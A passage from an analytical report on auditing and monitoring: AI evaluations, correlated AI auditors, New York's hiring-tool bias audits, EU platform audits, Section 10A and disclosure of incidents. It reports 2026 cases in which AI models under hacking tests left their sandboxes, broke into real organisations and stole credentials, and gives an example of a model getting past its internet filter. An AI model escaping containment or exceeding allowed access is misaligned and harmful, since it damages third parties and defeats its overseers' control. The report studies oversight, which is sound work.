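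This shows the value of follow-up questions, but it also depended on Anthropic looking for and admitting its own mistake. METR sought some independent confirmation by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could also contact other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had completed only one interview. It found no substantial inconsistencies, but one employee's account is not enough to confirm a whole company's answers. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models.

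METR acknowledged these limits when it announced the review, saying that it had taken many of Anthropic's claims on good faith and that its current practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review. In a pilot study of several AI companies the following year, METR had more freedom to publish because the companies had no right to approve its industry-wide report. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) warns that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

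### When one AI system checks another

Companies increasingly use AI to check the work of other AI systems, because it can read far more than people can. But two systems built on the same model may miss the same faults. Suppose system A misses a fault with probability *p*<sub>A</sub> and system B misses it with probability *p*<sub>B</sub>. The chance that both miss it is

*p*<sub>A</sub>*p*<sub>B</sub> + *ρ*√[*p*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>)*p*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>)]

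Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two systems' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both systems miss exactly the same faults. If each system misses 10 per cent of faults and the misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. With a correlation of 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.09, and the total rises to 5.5 per cent. With a correlation of 1, both miss the same 10 per cent, so the second system catches no faults that the first missed.

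*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) uses this reasoning to argue that an AI auditor should not share its underlying model, tools or safeguards with the system it audits. In its model, a shared component makes some faults invisible to both systems, and each system misses the remaining faults independently. With the figures above, about 5.3 per cent of faults would be invisible to every auditor with the same shared parts. Adding a hundred such auditors could not bring the miss rate below that level, but adding a single independent one would bring it down to 1 per cent.

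Using a different company's model should lower the correlation but may not remove it. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a classic experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed together far more often than expected by chance, probably because some inputs were hard for everyone. They also cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent votes. A company can estimate the correlation for its own systems by planting faults and counting how many both systems miss, but the estimate may not hold for faults nobody thought to plant.

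### What unprepared evidence costs

Surprise visits give the supervised party less time to prepare. The monitor needs a contractual right to immediate entry, since half an hour at the gate may be enough for the site to unlock exits it normally keeps locked. The monitor may have to come back if the right manager is away or the records are not ready. Surprise does not protect against deception that is permanently in place, such as a false set of payroll records.

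Monitors can guard against records selected by the factory by drawing their own samples. If 5 per cent of a factory's payroll entries are false, a random sample of 20 has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 59 has a 95 per cent chance. The monitor needs a complete list to draw from and a way to recognise a false entry, such as by asking workers privately what they earned. Interviews take more time, and workers need protection from dismissal if they are to answer honestly.

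An evaluator of AI models can write new tests that look like ordinary work. This takes expertise and time, but outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release, according to an NPR interview with Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities. A realistic test also becomes less useful if developers train later models on it, so the evaluator may have to keep it secret and replace it regularly.

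Data from real use is the hardest to stage, because the supervised party would have to behave well all the time. But it can contain customers' private information, and it is hard to compare because conditions vary so much. Most of it becomes available only after the cars are on the road or the public is using the model, when any violation it reveals may already have done harm.

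## Auditing AI systems already in use

An auditor of a system already in use can study its effects on real people. A hiring tool leaves records of the applicants it rejected, and anyone with an account can see what a video platform recommends. But a live system is harder to assess than a finished model awaiting release, because its developer keeps updating it and each customer may set it up differently. Most of the evidence of harm is in the records of the operator, the business that uses the system. The operator may even decide whether an audit law applies to it.

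Updates can make an accurate audit out of date. Suppose an auditor correctly finds no violation, the developer then updates the system every month, and each update has a 5 per cent chance of introducing one. The chance that at least one update has introduced a violation is 26 per cent after six months and 46 per cent after a year.

New York City and the European Union both require yearly independent audits of systems in use, and both let the supervised party hire the auditor.

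### New York's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to screen candidates with an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. After delays, the law took effect in July 2023.

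The auditor's main task is to calculate *impact ratios*. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool passes 30 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look into possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

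The auditor has to calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The combined figures can show a gap that doesn't appear in the others. In one example from the city's rules, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". The ratio for women is 0.82, but for Asian women it is 0.33. Only 12 Asian women applied, and three scored above the median. If a fourth had, their ratio would have been 0.44, so a low figure for a small group should be read cautiously.

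For tools that give scores, as this one does, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This comparison can miss bias among the highest scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the shares are equal, but if an employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, all 20 could still be men.

The employer must ensure that the tool has been audited, though the vendor may arrange the audit. The rules disqualify an auditor who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either. The client may still choose and pay the auditor.

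Auditors normally have to use historical data, meaning records of real people the tool has assessed. In the rules' example, the vendor collects the records from several employers and passes them to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in AI auditing, notes that the law allows an audit to leave out some historical data, such as data from particular periods, if the summary discloses this. The law also does not specify how the auditor gets access to the tool.

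Pooling data from several employers can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose ten employers each use the same tool on 100 men and 100 women. At nine of them, it passes 50 men and 50 women. The tenth has configured the tool differently, and it passes 50 men and 25 women, a female-to-male ratio of 0.5. Across all ten employers, the tool passes 500 men and 475 women, a ratio of 0.95. The tenth employer may rely on the pooled audit if it gave the auditor its own data.

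An audit expires after a year, but neither the law nor the rules require a new one when the vendor changes the tool. A vendor could replace the underlying model the day after the audit, and employers could keep citing the old result. A big enough change arguably creates a different tool that needs its own audit, but the rules set no threshold. Illinois has considered a draft rule that would require employers to notify staff within 30 days of adopting a new or substantially updated AI system, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The draft would not require anyone to test the updated system.

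### What employers posted

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for the audits of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool. The 267 employers advertising jobs in the city accounted for 14 of the audits and 12 of the notices.

These low numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some had no such tool, and others may have sent their notices by email. Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide that a tool falls outside the law. The law covers a score only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, it applies if an employer gives the tool's score a weight of 40 per cent, an interview 30 and references 30. If the employer changes the weights to 35,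 35 and 30, the law no longer applies, even with the same tool and applicants, unless the score is used to overrule other conclusions.

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or exempt from it. Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample was largely made up of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the pattern may differ in other kinds of work.

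The audits that employers did post were almost all favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, and did not reply to the researchers' enquiry.

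In the cases the auditors described, the client received the audit report but kept it from job applicants, so a better or more independent auditor would not have helped. The client also had a financial reason to stay silent. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year and point out that a discrimination case, in which a posted audit could serve as evidence, may cost far more. In December 2025 New York State amended its human rights law to expressly recognise that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects alone. The National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* says this largely confirms what the courts already allowed. The amendment may still make employers more nervous about posting a bad ratio, though it also gives them a reason to stop using a biased tool.

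Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, because small numbers give erratic results. Even the posted audits lacked a fifth of the ratios for this reason, and most of the missing ones were for indigenous groups.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies' audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These potential problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors'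 independence, the data and methods, and the public posting.

The Comptroller may have been wrong about some of these potential violations, but even if half were not violations, the department had missed most of the rest. The review also covered only 32 companies already known to have posted an audit, which left out employers that had posted nothing, where the worst violations may be.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, and it received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, 75 per cent of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that one test caller was told to complain to the employer. Complaints would be a poor source even if the helpline worked, because rejected applicants may not know that an automated tool was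 used.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Its first point is weak because its reviews and complaint system were both bad at finding such evidence. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better reviews of bias audits. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that advises employers on these audits, and the firm gains if employers expect stricter enforcement.

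### The audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act sets duties for online platforms on matters such as illegal content, advertising and the protection of children. Under Article 37, platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must have an independent audit at least once a year. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, designates the services that need an audit, so it is harder for them to claim an exemption than it is for New York's employers.

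The platform hires and pays the auditor. Article 37 contains three rules meant to limit the auditor's dependence on the platform. An audit firm may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. It also may not audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years or charge a fee that depends on the result. These rules address some of the conflicts of interest found in financial auditing, but the platform can still replace an auditor it dislikes.

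Under the Act, the auditor can give one of three opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" (*Auditing Recommender Systems*, 2023). Any opinion other than "positive" must come with recommendations and a timetable for carrying them out. In practice, auditors give separate opinions on individual duties, and sometimes decline to give one.

Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that 18 of the 19 services in the first round of audits, published in 2024, received at least one negative opinion. Most individual opinions were positive, however. KPMG, which is one of the auditors, found in its *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) that the share of positive opinions rose from 72 per cent in the first round to 79 per cent in the second, while the share of negative opinions fell from 11 to 6 per cent.

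Platforms may have improved, but the two rounds are not strictly comparable. The second included four new services, and X (formerly Twitter) had replaced an unusually critical auditor. KPMG's three categories also add up to 100 per cent in both years, which suggests that KPMG left out duties on which auditors gave no opinion.

The opinions are also hard to compare because auditors tested the same duty in different ways. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One duty requires platforms to let users change how content is recommended to them. For YouTube, EY said it had compared the recommendations before and after changing the settings. For Facebook and Instagram, EY said it had checked that the settings were available and easy to reach. KPMG said it could not get enough evidence to assess every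 change TikTok had made to its recommender systems during the audit period.

TikTok received a negative conclusion and the other three received positive ones, but the difference may come from KPMG's stricter view of what counts as enough evidence rather than from worse controls at TikTok. Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, so the auditors may have done more than they described.

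Some audits also took the platform's data at face value. The Act bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. EY treated the age that Facebook and Instagram users stated as reasonably certain, so a 14-year-old who claimed to be 21 would count as an adult. A platform's explanations of its own recommendations can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of TikTok accounts that had never posted a comment. TikTok's explanation for 34 per cent of the videos shown to these accounts was that the user had commented on similar videos.

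Other studies of the audits found similar weaknesses. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms' audits on the duty to let influencers declare their advertising. All eight passed, although their auditors understood the duty differently and tested it with varying rigour. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) examined the audit reports on 19 platforms and search engines and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' disclosures.

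Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors use simulated users. An auditor could set up some accounts that behave like teenagers and others that behave like adults, then compare the advertisements each group receives. This tests what the platform does instead of what its documents describe, and the auditor can repeat the test after an update. But details such as session length can change the results, so the auditor has to publish the set-up and try several versions of it. Simulated accounts also can't show how real users understand or react to what they see.

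### Comparing the auditors with the Commission

The auditors have made it difficult to check these audits against the Commission's findings on the same duties. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. All three belong to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that in many cases advises auditors to give no conclusion on a duty the Commission is already investigating. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok withheld opinions on those platforms' duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as threats to public health and democratic debate.

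The coalition argues that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Both are real difficulties, but an auditor could still publish its tests and results and leave the legal conclusion to the Commission. When an auditor withholds its opinion, readers lose a second view on the duties the Commission already suspects were violated.

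X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave opinions on duties under investigation, and some were negative. FTI found basic gaps in X's assessment of how its content recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of its data risks but could not produce it for FTI. X then declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, partly because the Commission might interpret the duties differently.

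For the second round, X hired BDO, another member of the coalition. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. X was free to change auditors, and nothing proves that it did so to avoid criticism. But because of the change, its latest audit no longer contained the negative opinions, although X had not fixed the problems in the way FTI recommended. X's argument about interpretation was also only partly convincing, since how one reads the law doesn't affect whether X can produce a document.

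In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act, over advertising transparency and a verification badge that misled users. The fine is not evidence for or against FTI's opinions on systemic risk, which falls under a different duty that the Commission was still investigating.

### What to look for in the audit

A reader deciding whether to rely on an audit of a live system should look for five things:

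- The version tested, including the customer's settings. New York employers must post the date they started using a tool, but not its version number.
- The dates of the evidence as well as of the report. X's *Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers the period to 30 June 2025 but came out in late November, when its newest evidence was almost five months old.
- The source of the data. The reader needs to know who selected it, what they left out, and whether it came from real use or from a test.
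- The people in the data, including those the auditor could not classify. One example in New York's rules leaves out 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. If all 250 were women whom the tool rejected, the impact ratio for women would fall from 0.98 to 0.81.
- The changes that would require a new audit. A date alone is not enough for a system that changes every month.

The Digital Services Act partly provides such a trigger. It requires a platform to carry out its own new risk assessment, but not to commission a new audit, before it introduces a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on systemic risks. The platform largely decides what counts as critical. According to Albert, auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to carry out these assessments, but did not say whether any particular feature should already have had one.

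A contract could be more specific and require a new audit when the developer replaces the model, when the operator changes the passing score, or when the system starts to assess a new group of people. No such list will cover every change, so the operator could also recalculate the impact ratios every month from its own records and call the auditor back if one falls below an agreed level. The auditor would need to check those records from time to time, because otherwise the operator would control the figures that trigger its next audit.

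## Deciding who must be told of a violation, and how soon

A monitor that reports only to its client can report every violation it notices and still leave the people at risk uninformed. Some of New York's bias auditors delivered results to employers who then declined to post them, so the reporting probability *r* was 1 for those employers and zero for job applicants.

### Why a monitor may tell only its client

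Monitoring contracts usually require confidentiality to protect trade secrets and customers' data. If the clause has no exception for violations, it covers them too, and a monitor that warns an outsider about one may breach its contract even if everything it says is true.

Early evidence is also usually incomplete. The client may have an innocent explanation that the monitor can't quickly check, so waiting seems fair. But the monitor may keep waiting, because the client controls most of the evidence that would settle the matter.

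A client may sue a monitor over a wrong accusation, and a correct one may reveal the monitor's own mistakes. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that, after AI models broke into real organisations during tests in 2026, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said a mainstream security firm could face lawsuits and regulatory action for similar errors.

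A monitor may also stay silent because it expects the client to report the violation. Suppose the monitor thinks an unreported violation would do $1 million of harm and that reporting it would cost the monitor $100,000. It would report if nobody else knew. But if it is 95 per cent sure that the client will report, its silence adds only $50,000 of expected harm, which is less than the cost of reporting. The client may reason the same way about the monitor, and then neither reports.

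Finally, the monitor may not know whether to contact the police, a regulator, the victim or the press. If it picks the wrong one, it takes all the risks above without any benefit.

### Section 10A

Section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, sets a procedure for auditors of public companies who find information suggesting that an illegal act has or may have occurred.

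1. The auditor determines whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and, if so, how it could affect the accounts.
2. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor tells management as soon as practicable and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows.
3. The auditor then looks at the response. It must report its conclusions directly to the board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, management and the board have not taken timely and appropriate action, and that failure is likely to justify a non-standard audit report or the auditor's resignation.
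4. The company has one business day to notify the SEC and to give the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the auditor doesn't receive the copy in time, it has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. It can't avoid this by resigning.

The law shields the auditor from private lawsuits over the findings in that report, and the SEC can seek a fine if the auditor wilfully fails to send it.

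The auditor should receive a copy of the client's notice, so it doesn't have to guess whether the client has reported, and it knows to act if no copy arrives. The procedure also specifies the recipient, overrides confidentiality and reduces the legal risk. It does less to resolve doubt, because all three conditions in the third step depend on the auditor's judgement. An auditor that wants to keep the client can decide that the board's response was good enough.

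Section 10A reports to the SEC are rare. In a 2003 review, the US General Accounting Office counted 29 between 1996 and May 2003, or about four a year. The low count could mean that the threat of a report makes boards fix problems at the second or third step, or that auditors avoid reaching the conclusion that would oblige them to report.

### How often auditors expose fraud

Research on who exposes corporate fraud gives some reason to doubt auditors' reliability. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied reported cases at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Auditors accounted for about 10 per cent of detections and the SEC for 7 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for employees and 13 per cent each for the media and industry regulators.

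These figures are shares of the frauds that became public, so they are not estimates of *q*, the chance that a monitor exposes a given violation. They leave out any fraud that an auditor stopped privately before it grew, which makes auditors look worse than they are. They also leave out frauds that nobody exposed, including those an auditor noticed and kept quiet about.

In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same three economists tried to estimate how many frauds stay hidden. They used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which forced its clients to find new auditors. The new auditors had no earlier opinion to defend and good reason to expose Andersen's failures. The economists compared the frauds that surfaced at these companies with those at other companies, and estimated that only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times. The method assumes that Andersen's clients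 were no more prone to fraud than other companies. The true share is higher than a third if they were more prone, and lower if the extra scrutiny still missed some frauds.

Auditors do even worse in a survey of a different kind of fraud, mostly employees stealing from their employers. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Report to the Nations* (2024) found that external auditors were the first to detect 3 per cent of cases, while tips uncovered 43 per cent. The amounts stolen were often too small for an audit of the accounts to catch.

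People who give tips often suffer for it. In the 2010 study, 82 per cent of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names said they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their duties significantly changed. Employees exposed 41 per cent of frauds in health care, where they can often claim part of the money the government recovers, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The gap suggests that a reward can offset some of the risk, though other differences between the industries may explain part of it.

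### The 2026 testing incidents

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers and testers had to decide whom to tell after models under test reached the systems of real organisations. Four of the developers had used the same contractor, Irregular. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* describes it as a Tel Aviv company with roughly 45 employees that tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The tests in question were supposed to run in an isolated simulated network, but a set-up mistake left it connected to the internet.

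Anthropic found its cases by reviewing the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. It began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a separate test. In six of the runs, models had broken into three organisations through Irregular's test environment, as Anthropic describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the most serious case, they obtained login credentials and access to several hundred rows of data.

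The earliest incident dated from April, about three months before Anthropic found it. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until the July review, and the delay is not evidence of concealment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test records. A random 1 per cent sample of those 141,006 runs would have had only about a 6 per cent chance of including any of the six.

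In this case the client, Anthropic, notified the monitor, Irregular, on 27 July. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, according to OpenAI (2026), and says it told all the affected developers in late July. OpenAI went public six days after Irregular notified it. Meta confirmed its own case on 5 August, the day The Information reported it, according to Griffin and Metz in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*.

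Google waited about seven weeks. Its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, and Google said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked about it in September. According to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*, Google thought the incident did not warrant disclosure because the model had done no damage and had stopped once it recognised that the systems were real. Google compared the incident to a bug bounty, in which a company rewards outsiders for finding security flaws.

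The comparison is weak because a company that offers a bug bounty has invited people to look for flaws. Google's decision is easier to defend by considering who needed to act. Google says it told the three companies and the authorities, which could do more about the breaches than the public could. But Google was judging how serious its own model's conduct was, and outsiders could not question that judgement until a newspaper found out.

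The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident in its own tests, in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, models took 19 actions aimed at real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI then notified GitHub, the software platform where much of the activity took place, and worked with it to warn the users a model had contacted. AISI found no resulting harm.

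| Tests | Occurrence | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, with Irregular | From April | 24 July | 27 July, but Anthropic had not reached one of the three by 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI's models, with Irregular | Unknown | Unknown; Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | By 4 August; exact date unknown | 4 August |
| Meta's model, with Irregular | Unknown | Unknown; Irregular told Meta in late July | Date unknown | 5 August |
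| Google's model, with Irregular | May | Unknown; Irregular told Google in late July | Date unknown | 18 September |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, at AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub before publication; exact dates unknown | 4 August |

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dates all of Irregular's incidents to May, but Anthropic's case was in April. Meta did not give a date for its incident, according to *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (ARY News, 2026).

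The column showing when victims were told is the least complete, though it matters most to them. An organisation can't replace stolen credentials until it knows about the theft, and the two that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Only Anthropic gave the date it contacted its victims. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* quotes a Google executive as saying that the company "ensured the three entities were made aware", which leaves open when they were told and by whom.

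AISI had no paying client to protect, and it published within a week of detecting its incident. But OpenAI says it did not hear from AISI until 3 August, six days after the detection and a day before publication. AISI may have spent that time working out which model had done what, though a short early warning would have let OpenAI check for similar behaviour elsewhere.

### The contractor's account

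Irregular was in an awkward position for a monitor, because reporting what the models had done also meant reporting its own error. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its engineers made up a company name for one test and failed to notice that it matched a real website. Some models then attacked the real site. Irregular says it disabled the test, made sure the affected parties were notified, and had fixed the problem before Anthropic's announcement on 30 July.

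It also explains why the breaches were hard to spot. They occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually late in the run. Ordinary security software was little help, because a test of hacking ability is full of activity that looks like an attack. This explanation is plausible, and the rate fits Anthropic's figure of six runs in 141,006. But Anthropic concedes that checking the internet connection before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

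Other parts of the account are less satisfactory. Irregular attributes the issue to a single test scenario, while Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different one. A shared mistake about internet access could explain all three, but the matching name could not. Irregular also did not say how many incidents there were, as The Record pointed out. The developers' separate counts add up to eight breached organisations, but some may be counted more than once, since several models attacked the site with the matching name.

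Irregular says it waited to publish its post until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly, out of respect for their processes. When The Record covered the post, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had come forward. Irregular had told Google in late July, so unless it revised the wording later, it either did not count Google as relevant or was wrong. Readers could easily have concluded that only those three developers were affected.

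Irregular had already avoided the question once, on 7 August, when a reporter asked whether the companies known to the public were the only ones affected. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that the firm could not "go into further details" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Outsiders don't know what Irregular's contracts allowed it to say. Even if they forbade it to name a client, it might still have been able to say that there was at least one more.

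Irregular warned its clients and says the victims were told too, but it left each client to decide when to make its own case public. It proposes that organisations agree in advance on a framework for sharing evidence, such as test records, with each other. OpenAI has promised clearer processes for notification and escalation.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify that a test environment is sealed, tell the model what is off limits and watch the runs live. If a model goes out of bounds, the monitoring system should alert a person and end the test. These practices should raise the detection probability *d*, but the published list includes no rule on whom outside the test that person must tell, or by when.

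### An escalation clause

A contract for testing AI models could fill that gap with a clause along these lines:

1. *Trigger.* The duty to report begins when a member of either party's staff has reasonable grounds to believe that a model under test has entered, changed or taken data from a system outside the agreed test. Neither party may wait until it has established the cause or the amount of harm.
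2. *Recipients.* The party that finds the incident must tell a named person at the other party, every affected organisation it can identify and a public authority named in the contract. The monitor must also warn any other client whose tests used the same set-up, without naming the first client.
3. *Deadline.* The other party and the affected organisations must hear within 24 hours. The authority must hear by the end of the next business day, and both parties must receive a copy of that notice. If the finder can't reach an affected organisation, it must keep trying and record each attempt.
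4. *Permission to bypass the client.* The monitor may contact the affected organisations and the authority without the client's consent. It must do so if no copy of the notice arrives in time. No confidentiality term in the contract limits this right.
5. *Protection.* Neither party may dismiss, sue or otherwise penalise a person or firm for a report made in good faith, even if it proves mistaken. The client must still pay the full fee and may not withdraw access that it has already agreed to give.

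A person needs to decide when a violation must be reported, because automated alerts would produce too many reports. If a filter wrongly flagged one run in a thousand, Anthropic's review would have produced about 141 false alarms alongside the six real cases. Requiring proof of harm would produce too few reports. Google, which believed its model had done no damage, could then have justified telling nobody.

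Each deadline runs from when someone recognises the incident, not from when it happened. Otherwise a company that found an old incident in its records would already be months late, and would have good reason not to search. The 24-hour limit is strict compared with the three days Anthropic took to contact the organisations after identifying its incidents. But the first notice can be very short, with only the system that was entered and the approximate time, so that the victim can start changing passwords.

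The monitor and the client both need a duty to report, because either can be at fault. In Irregular's tests, the monitor made the mistake and the client found the problem, so a clause that bound only the monitor would not have covered the first discovery. Some incidents may embarrass both parties, so employees must be able to go to the authority directly. The disputed dismissals at OpenAI are one reason the clause protects individuals as well as firms.

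The clause would not have forced Google to tell the public. Section 10A has the same limitation, because its notice goes to the SEC, not investors. The contract should set a separate date for a public statement, because victims need to know at once but publishing too early could help attackers exploit an unfixed weakness.

A contract also binds only the people who sign it. It can stop the client from suing the monitor, but it can't stop an affected organisation from suing or protect anyone from prosecution. Section 10A could give auditors some protection against lawsuits by outsiders because Congress wrote it into law. AI evaluators would need similar legislation for the same protection. Without it, a small testing firm that has caused a breach may still follow its lawyers' advice to say as little as possible.

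## Writing and publishing the report

A monitor can warn the victim of a breach in two lines, but a full report takes weeks to write. The supervised party usually sees a draft before the relying party does, and may ask the monitor to correct a mistake, remove a trade secret, soften the wording or change a conclusion. These requests affect what readers learn in very different ways, but the finished report may not show which ones the monitor granted.

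### Four ways to change a sentence

Suppose a monitor drafts this sentence about an AI company: "In March the model got past its internet filter 14 times, and managers had known about the gap since January." The company correctly points out that two of the 14 log entries are duplicates. The table shows what could happen next, depending on the company's powers.

| The company's power | The sentence as published | What the reader learns |
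|---|---|---|
| *Factual correction*: it points out an error, and the monitor decides whether to change the text | In March the model got past its internet filter 12 times, and managers had known about the gap since January. | The whole finding, with a better number |
| *Redaction*: it removes non-public information | In March the model got past (redacted) 12 times, and managers had known about the gap since January. | A safeguard failed and managers knew, but not which safeguard |
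| *Approval of wording*: it can insist on different language | In March the model occasionally got past its internet filter, an area managers had already identified for improvement. | Something minor happened, and managers were on top of it |
| *Control of conclusions*: it can decide what the monitor finds | The internet filter worked effectively in March. | Nothing true about the filter |

Approval of wording and control of conclusions are both forms of *editorial control*. Readers can't see where either has been used, though they can see a labelled redaction. But a broad redaction right can do much the same damage. If the contract lets the company remove anything non-public, it could cut the words about managers on the grounds that internal discussions are confidential. The remaining text would be true, but readers would mistake months of neglect for a problem the company hadn't known about.

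To allow for edits that hide a violation, let *s* be the chance that a reader of the published version recognises a violation the monitor reported in its draft. The formula then becomes *q* = *d* × *r* × *s*. If a monitor notices 80 per cent of violations and reports all of those in its draft, but edits make half of them unrecognisable, *q* is 0.4. A monitor that noticed only 40 per cent of violations and published them all plainly would inform the reader just as well.

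### Three consultants in New York

Between 2013 and 2015 the New York State Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, penalised three consulting firms over their reports on foreign banks. The banks had moved dollars through New York for clients in countries under US sanctions, and regulators relied on the consultants to establish what had happened. The department's orders, settlement agreements and investigation report describe how the wording of the consultants' reports changed.

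Deloitte's financial advisory arm reviewed past payments at Standard Chartered's New York branch under a 2004 agreement between the bank and regulators. Its draft report included a recommendation explaining how banks could evade money-laundering controls by misusing "cover payments", transfers between banks that did not have to name the customer. Standard Chartered objected, and Deloitte left the recommendation out of the final report. A Deloitte partner called this a "watered-down version" in an email quoted in the New York Department of Financial Services' 2012 order against the bank. In June 2013 Deloitte agreed to pay $10 million and to take no new consulting work for a year at institutions the department regulated. Deloitte welcomed the settlement and stressed that the department had not found that it knowingly helped to conceal money laundering.

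PwC searched dollar payments at Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ for dealings with sanctioned countries. While doing so, it learned of written instructions telling the bank's staff to leave out details that would have revealed such dealings. PwC's draft report said that if it had known about the instructions at the start, "we would have used a different approach for completing this project". The bank asked for a change, and the version regulators received said that the instructions would not have affected the completeness of the data and that PwC's method was appropriate. In August 2014 PwC agreed to pay $25 million and to stay away from such work for two years. It replied that the matter concerned a single engagement, completed more than six years earlier, and that its report had disclosed the relevant facts.

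PwC's reply has some merit, because even the altered passage mentioned the instructions. But the regulators also needed to know whether they could trust the search, and on that question PwC told them nearly the opposite of what it had first written.

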